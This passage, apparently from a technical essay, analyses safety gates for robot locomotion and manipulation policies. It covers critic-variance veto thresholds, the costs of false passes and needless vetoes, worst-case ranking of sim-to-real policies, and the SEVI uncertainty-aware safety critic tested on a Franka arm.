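The missing experiment would be small. The robot could run the vetoed policy on the same surfaces in a loose safety harness, with the kind of torque cap that Held and colleagues proposed. Suppose it fell in all three runs, while the approved policy, under the same restrictions, fell in none of its three. If the two policies were equally good, all three falls would occur under the vetoed one in only 1 of 20 possible arrangements. Somebody has to run a vetoed policy once, under protection, before other people can rely on the gate's vetoes, even though the gate is meant to prevent such runs.

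### A threshold that moves

Danesh and colleagues recomputed the threshold τ after retraining, so the second policy passed a different test from the one the first policy failed. They don't report either value of τ, so readers can't tell how much of the change from failing to passing came from lower disagreement and how much from a higher τ.

With the numbers, it would be easy to calculate how much of the improvement came from the variance and how much from the threshold. Suppose the log's variance falls from 20 to 18 while the threshold τ rises from 16 to 24. The ratio of variance to threshold falls from 1.25 to 0.75, and the policy passes. The new ratio is 0.6 times the old one, because the change in variance multiplies it by 0.9 and the change in threshold multiplies it by 0.67. On a logarithmic scale, about four fifths of the improvement came from the threshold.

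New critics need a new threshold, but it may be so high that no disagreement score exceeds it. An engineer can check for this by scoring a simulated control log that should fail, such as one from a body 6 kg heavier than the nominal one. The control log should come from outside both the nominal and repulsive ranges. If it also passes, the new gate can no longer veto a policy, and the real log's pass is not evidence that the policy is fit to deploy.

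### The price of each mistake

A false pass lets an unfit policy run. A false veto blocks a fit policy and wastes time. In UARL it also starts another round of widening, which may leave the policy more cautious than the task requires. Bethell and colleagues complain that safe exploration methods often sacrifice performance by producing overly conservative policies.

Suppose that 20 of every 100 candidate policies are unfit, a fall costs €40,000 in repairs, and blocking a fit policy costs €2,000 in lost time. The gate blocks 20% of the fit policies. The table shows the cost per 100 candidates.

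| Rule | Falls | Needless vetoes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy everything | €800,000 | €0 | €800,000 |
| Block everything | €0 | €160,000 | €160,000 |
| Gate that passes 10% of unfit policies | €80,000 | €32,000 | €112,000 |
| Gate that passes 30% of unfit policies | €240,000 | €32,000 | €272,000 |

The gate that passes 30% of unfit policies is much better than no gate, but it costs more than leaving the robot switched off. A gate breaks even with that option if it passes 16% of unfit policies. To be 95% confident that a gate passes fewer than 16%, an engineer would have to see it veto 18 unfit policies in a row. If a fall could injure someone and the cost were €4 million, the break-even point would drop to 0.16%, and the engineer would have to see about 1,900 vetoes in a row.

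Nobody appears to have measured this miss rate for UARL. In simulation, researchers could easily produce 18 unfit policies and run each one to see whether the robot falls. On hardware, testing even 18 would be a large experiment, and testing 1,900 would be infeasible. Where people stand near the robot, a pass should therefore justify only the next cautious step, such as a run in a harness.

SPiDR, the method of As and colleagues, builds uncertainty about the gap between simulation and reality into the safety constraints that the policy must satisfy during training. The policy learns to keep a safety margin where the simulated variants differ, so less depends on a single yes-or-no check after training.

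### Ranking policies by their worst case

Khor and Weng (2025), in *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, ran the kind of comparison that the Ant experiment lacks. Training reward usually levels off and then oscillates, which leaves engineers with many saved policies that look about equally good. They usually choose among them by trial and error on the robot. Khor and Weng looked for a number they could compute entirely in simulation and use to rank the policies by real performance.

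Their method takes the rewards a policy earned in simulation and asks how low the average could fall if bad moments became somewhat more common. If q is the share of time that the policy spent in each situation in simulation and ρ is the altered share, the limit on the change is

Σ ρ²/q − 1 ≤ k,

where a larger k permits a larger change. Suppose policy A earns 10 in 90% of its steps and 0 in the rest, while policy B always earns 8. Their averages are 9 and 8, so A ranks first. With k = 0.25, the share of A's bad steps can rise from 10% to 25%, which lowers its average to 7.5. B has no bad steps, so its average stays at 8, and B moves into first place.

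Khor and Weng trained walking policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, and ran them on the real robot to get their true ranking. Thirteen policies stepped in place on a flat floor, and five others walked over foam pads, baseballs and frisbees. The table gives each simulated ranking's correlation with the real one.

| Test | Plain simulation | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 13 policies, flat floor | below 0.25 | up to 0.55 |
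| 5 policies, obstacles, full reward | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 policies, obstacles, stability only, from undisturbed simulation | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| 5 policies, obstacles, stability only, from simulation with random pushes | −0.3 | up to 0.9 |

On the flat floor, the training reward correlated negatively with real performance. Scores from a simulation in which a trained adversary pushed the robot also had a correlation below 0.25 with real performance. Simulated scores can therefore be nearly useless for choosing among policies at the same stage, and critic variance needs testing before anyone assumes it would do better.

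The improvements are less certain than they look. The 0.55 comes from k = 2.5, the best of several settings, and Khor and Weng leave open how to choose k before seeing the real results. With five policies, a random order reaches 0.9 or better about 4% of the time, and trying several values of k makes such a score more likely to occur by chance.

Khor and Weng also claim to prove that the worst-case ranking is always at least as likely to be right as the plain one. The example of A and B contradicts this, because if the real robot behaves exactly as in simulation, A is better but the worst-case ranking puts B first. In their proof, they assume that shifting weight towards bad outcomes reduces the variance of the rewards, but for A it raises the variance from 9 to 18.75.

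A ranking can't replace a gate, because a ranking of five dangerous policies will still put one of them first. But it could help an engineer decide which policy to submit to the gate.

### A safety critic that estimates its own uncertainty

The most direct hardware evidence on uncertainty and safety comes from Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*. Their critic predicts the risk of a future safety violation instead of future reward. It also estimates how well the data support that prediction, using one network instead of an ensemble. For each state and action the network outputs the predicted risk and three further numbers, ν, α and β, from which it calculates the uncertainty

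β / (ν(α − 1)).

Here ν acts roughly like a count of the observations behind the prediction, while α and β describe the noise. If α is 3 and β is 2, the uncertainty is 1 when ν is 1 and 0.1 when ν is 10. Training includes a penalty for high evidence where the network's prediction is wrong.

SEVI, the complete system, checks every action before the robot performs it. If either the risk or the uncertainty reaches its threshold, a separate recovery policy takes over and moves the robot to a safer position. Shithil and Liu set both thresholds using 50 successful and 50 failed runs, then kept them fixed.

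SEVI was tested on a Franka arm that had to insert a USB connector without pressing too hard or touching protected parts of a motherboard. The shifted condition added unfamiliar objects and rearranged the cables. The next table compares SEVI with an ensemble of five safety critics. Calibration error is the average gap between a method's confidence and its observed accuracy.

| Condition | Method | Unsafe runs flagged | Safe runs left alone | AUROC of uncertainty | Calibration error |
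|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Ensemble | 82% | 75% | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| Familiar | SEVI | 82% | 86% | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| Shifted | Ensemble | 43% | 85% | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| Shifted | SEVI | 57% | 91% | 0.94 | 0.09 |

Under shift, the ensemble missed more than half of the unsafe runs, and SEVI missed 43%. Both rates are far above the 16% break-even point in the repair-cost example, although that figure concerned whole policies and these concern single runs. The ensemble's AUROC hardly changed, so its uncertainty still ranked cases about as well as before. The misses may have occurred because the shift moved the scores relative to a fixed threshold. An engineer who sets the threshold on familiar data could miss many dangerous runs even if the signal ranks them well.

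The uncertainty estimate improved safety during learning. Shithil and Liu trained the arm in three separate three-hour sessions per method. With no safety check, there were an average of 56 unsafe events per session. A check on predicted risk alone reduced this to 32, and a check on both risk and uncertainty reduced it to 15. The final success rate was 83% with both, compared with 66% with risk alone. Shithil and Liu did not run the five-critic ensemble in these sessions, so the results don't show whether critic disagreement would have helped as much.

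These results don't transfer directly to UARL's gate. The shifts changed what the arm saw and how the cables lay, but not the arm's mass or motors. SEVI also supervises a policy that is already acting on the robot, and its thresholds are set using recorded failures, which an engineer who has never run the candidate policy doesn't have.

Across the USB task and two simulated ones, the combined check had 23.5% fewer unsafe events than risk alone and 31.1% fewer than uncertainty alone, which implies that uncertainty alone allowed about 11% more unsafe events than risk alone. UARL's gate also relies on uncertainty alone. An engineer could add a requirement that the critics' average prediction on the log stay close to its usual level on familiar data. That would catch cases where the critics all predict low values because the robot is about to fall, but not cases where they share a mistaken high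 estimate, because the variance doesn't measure shared error.
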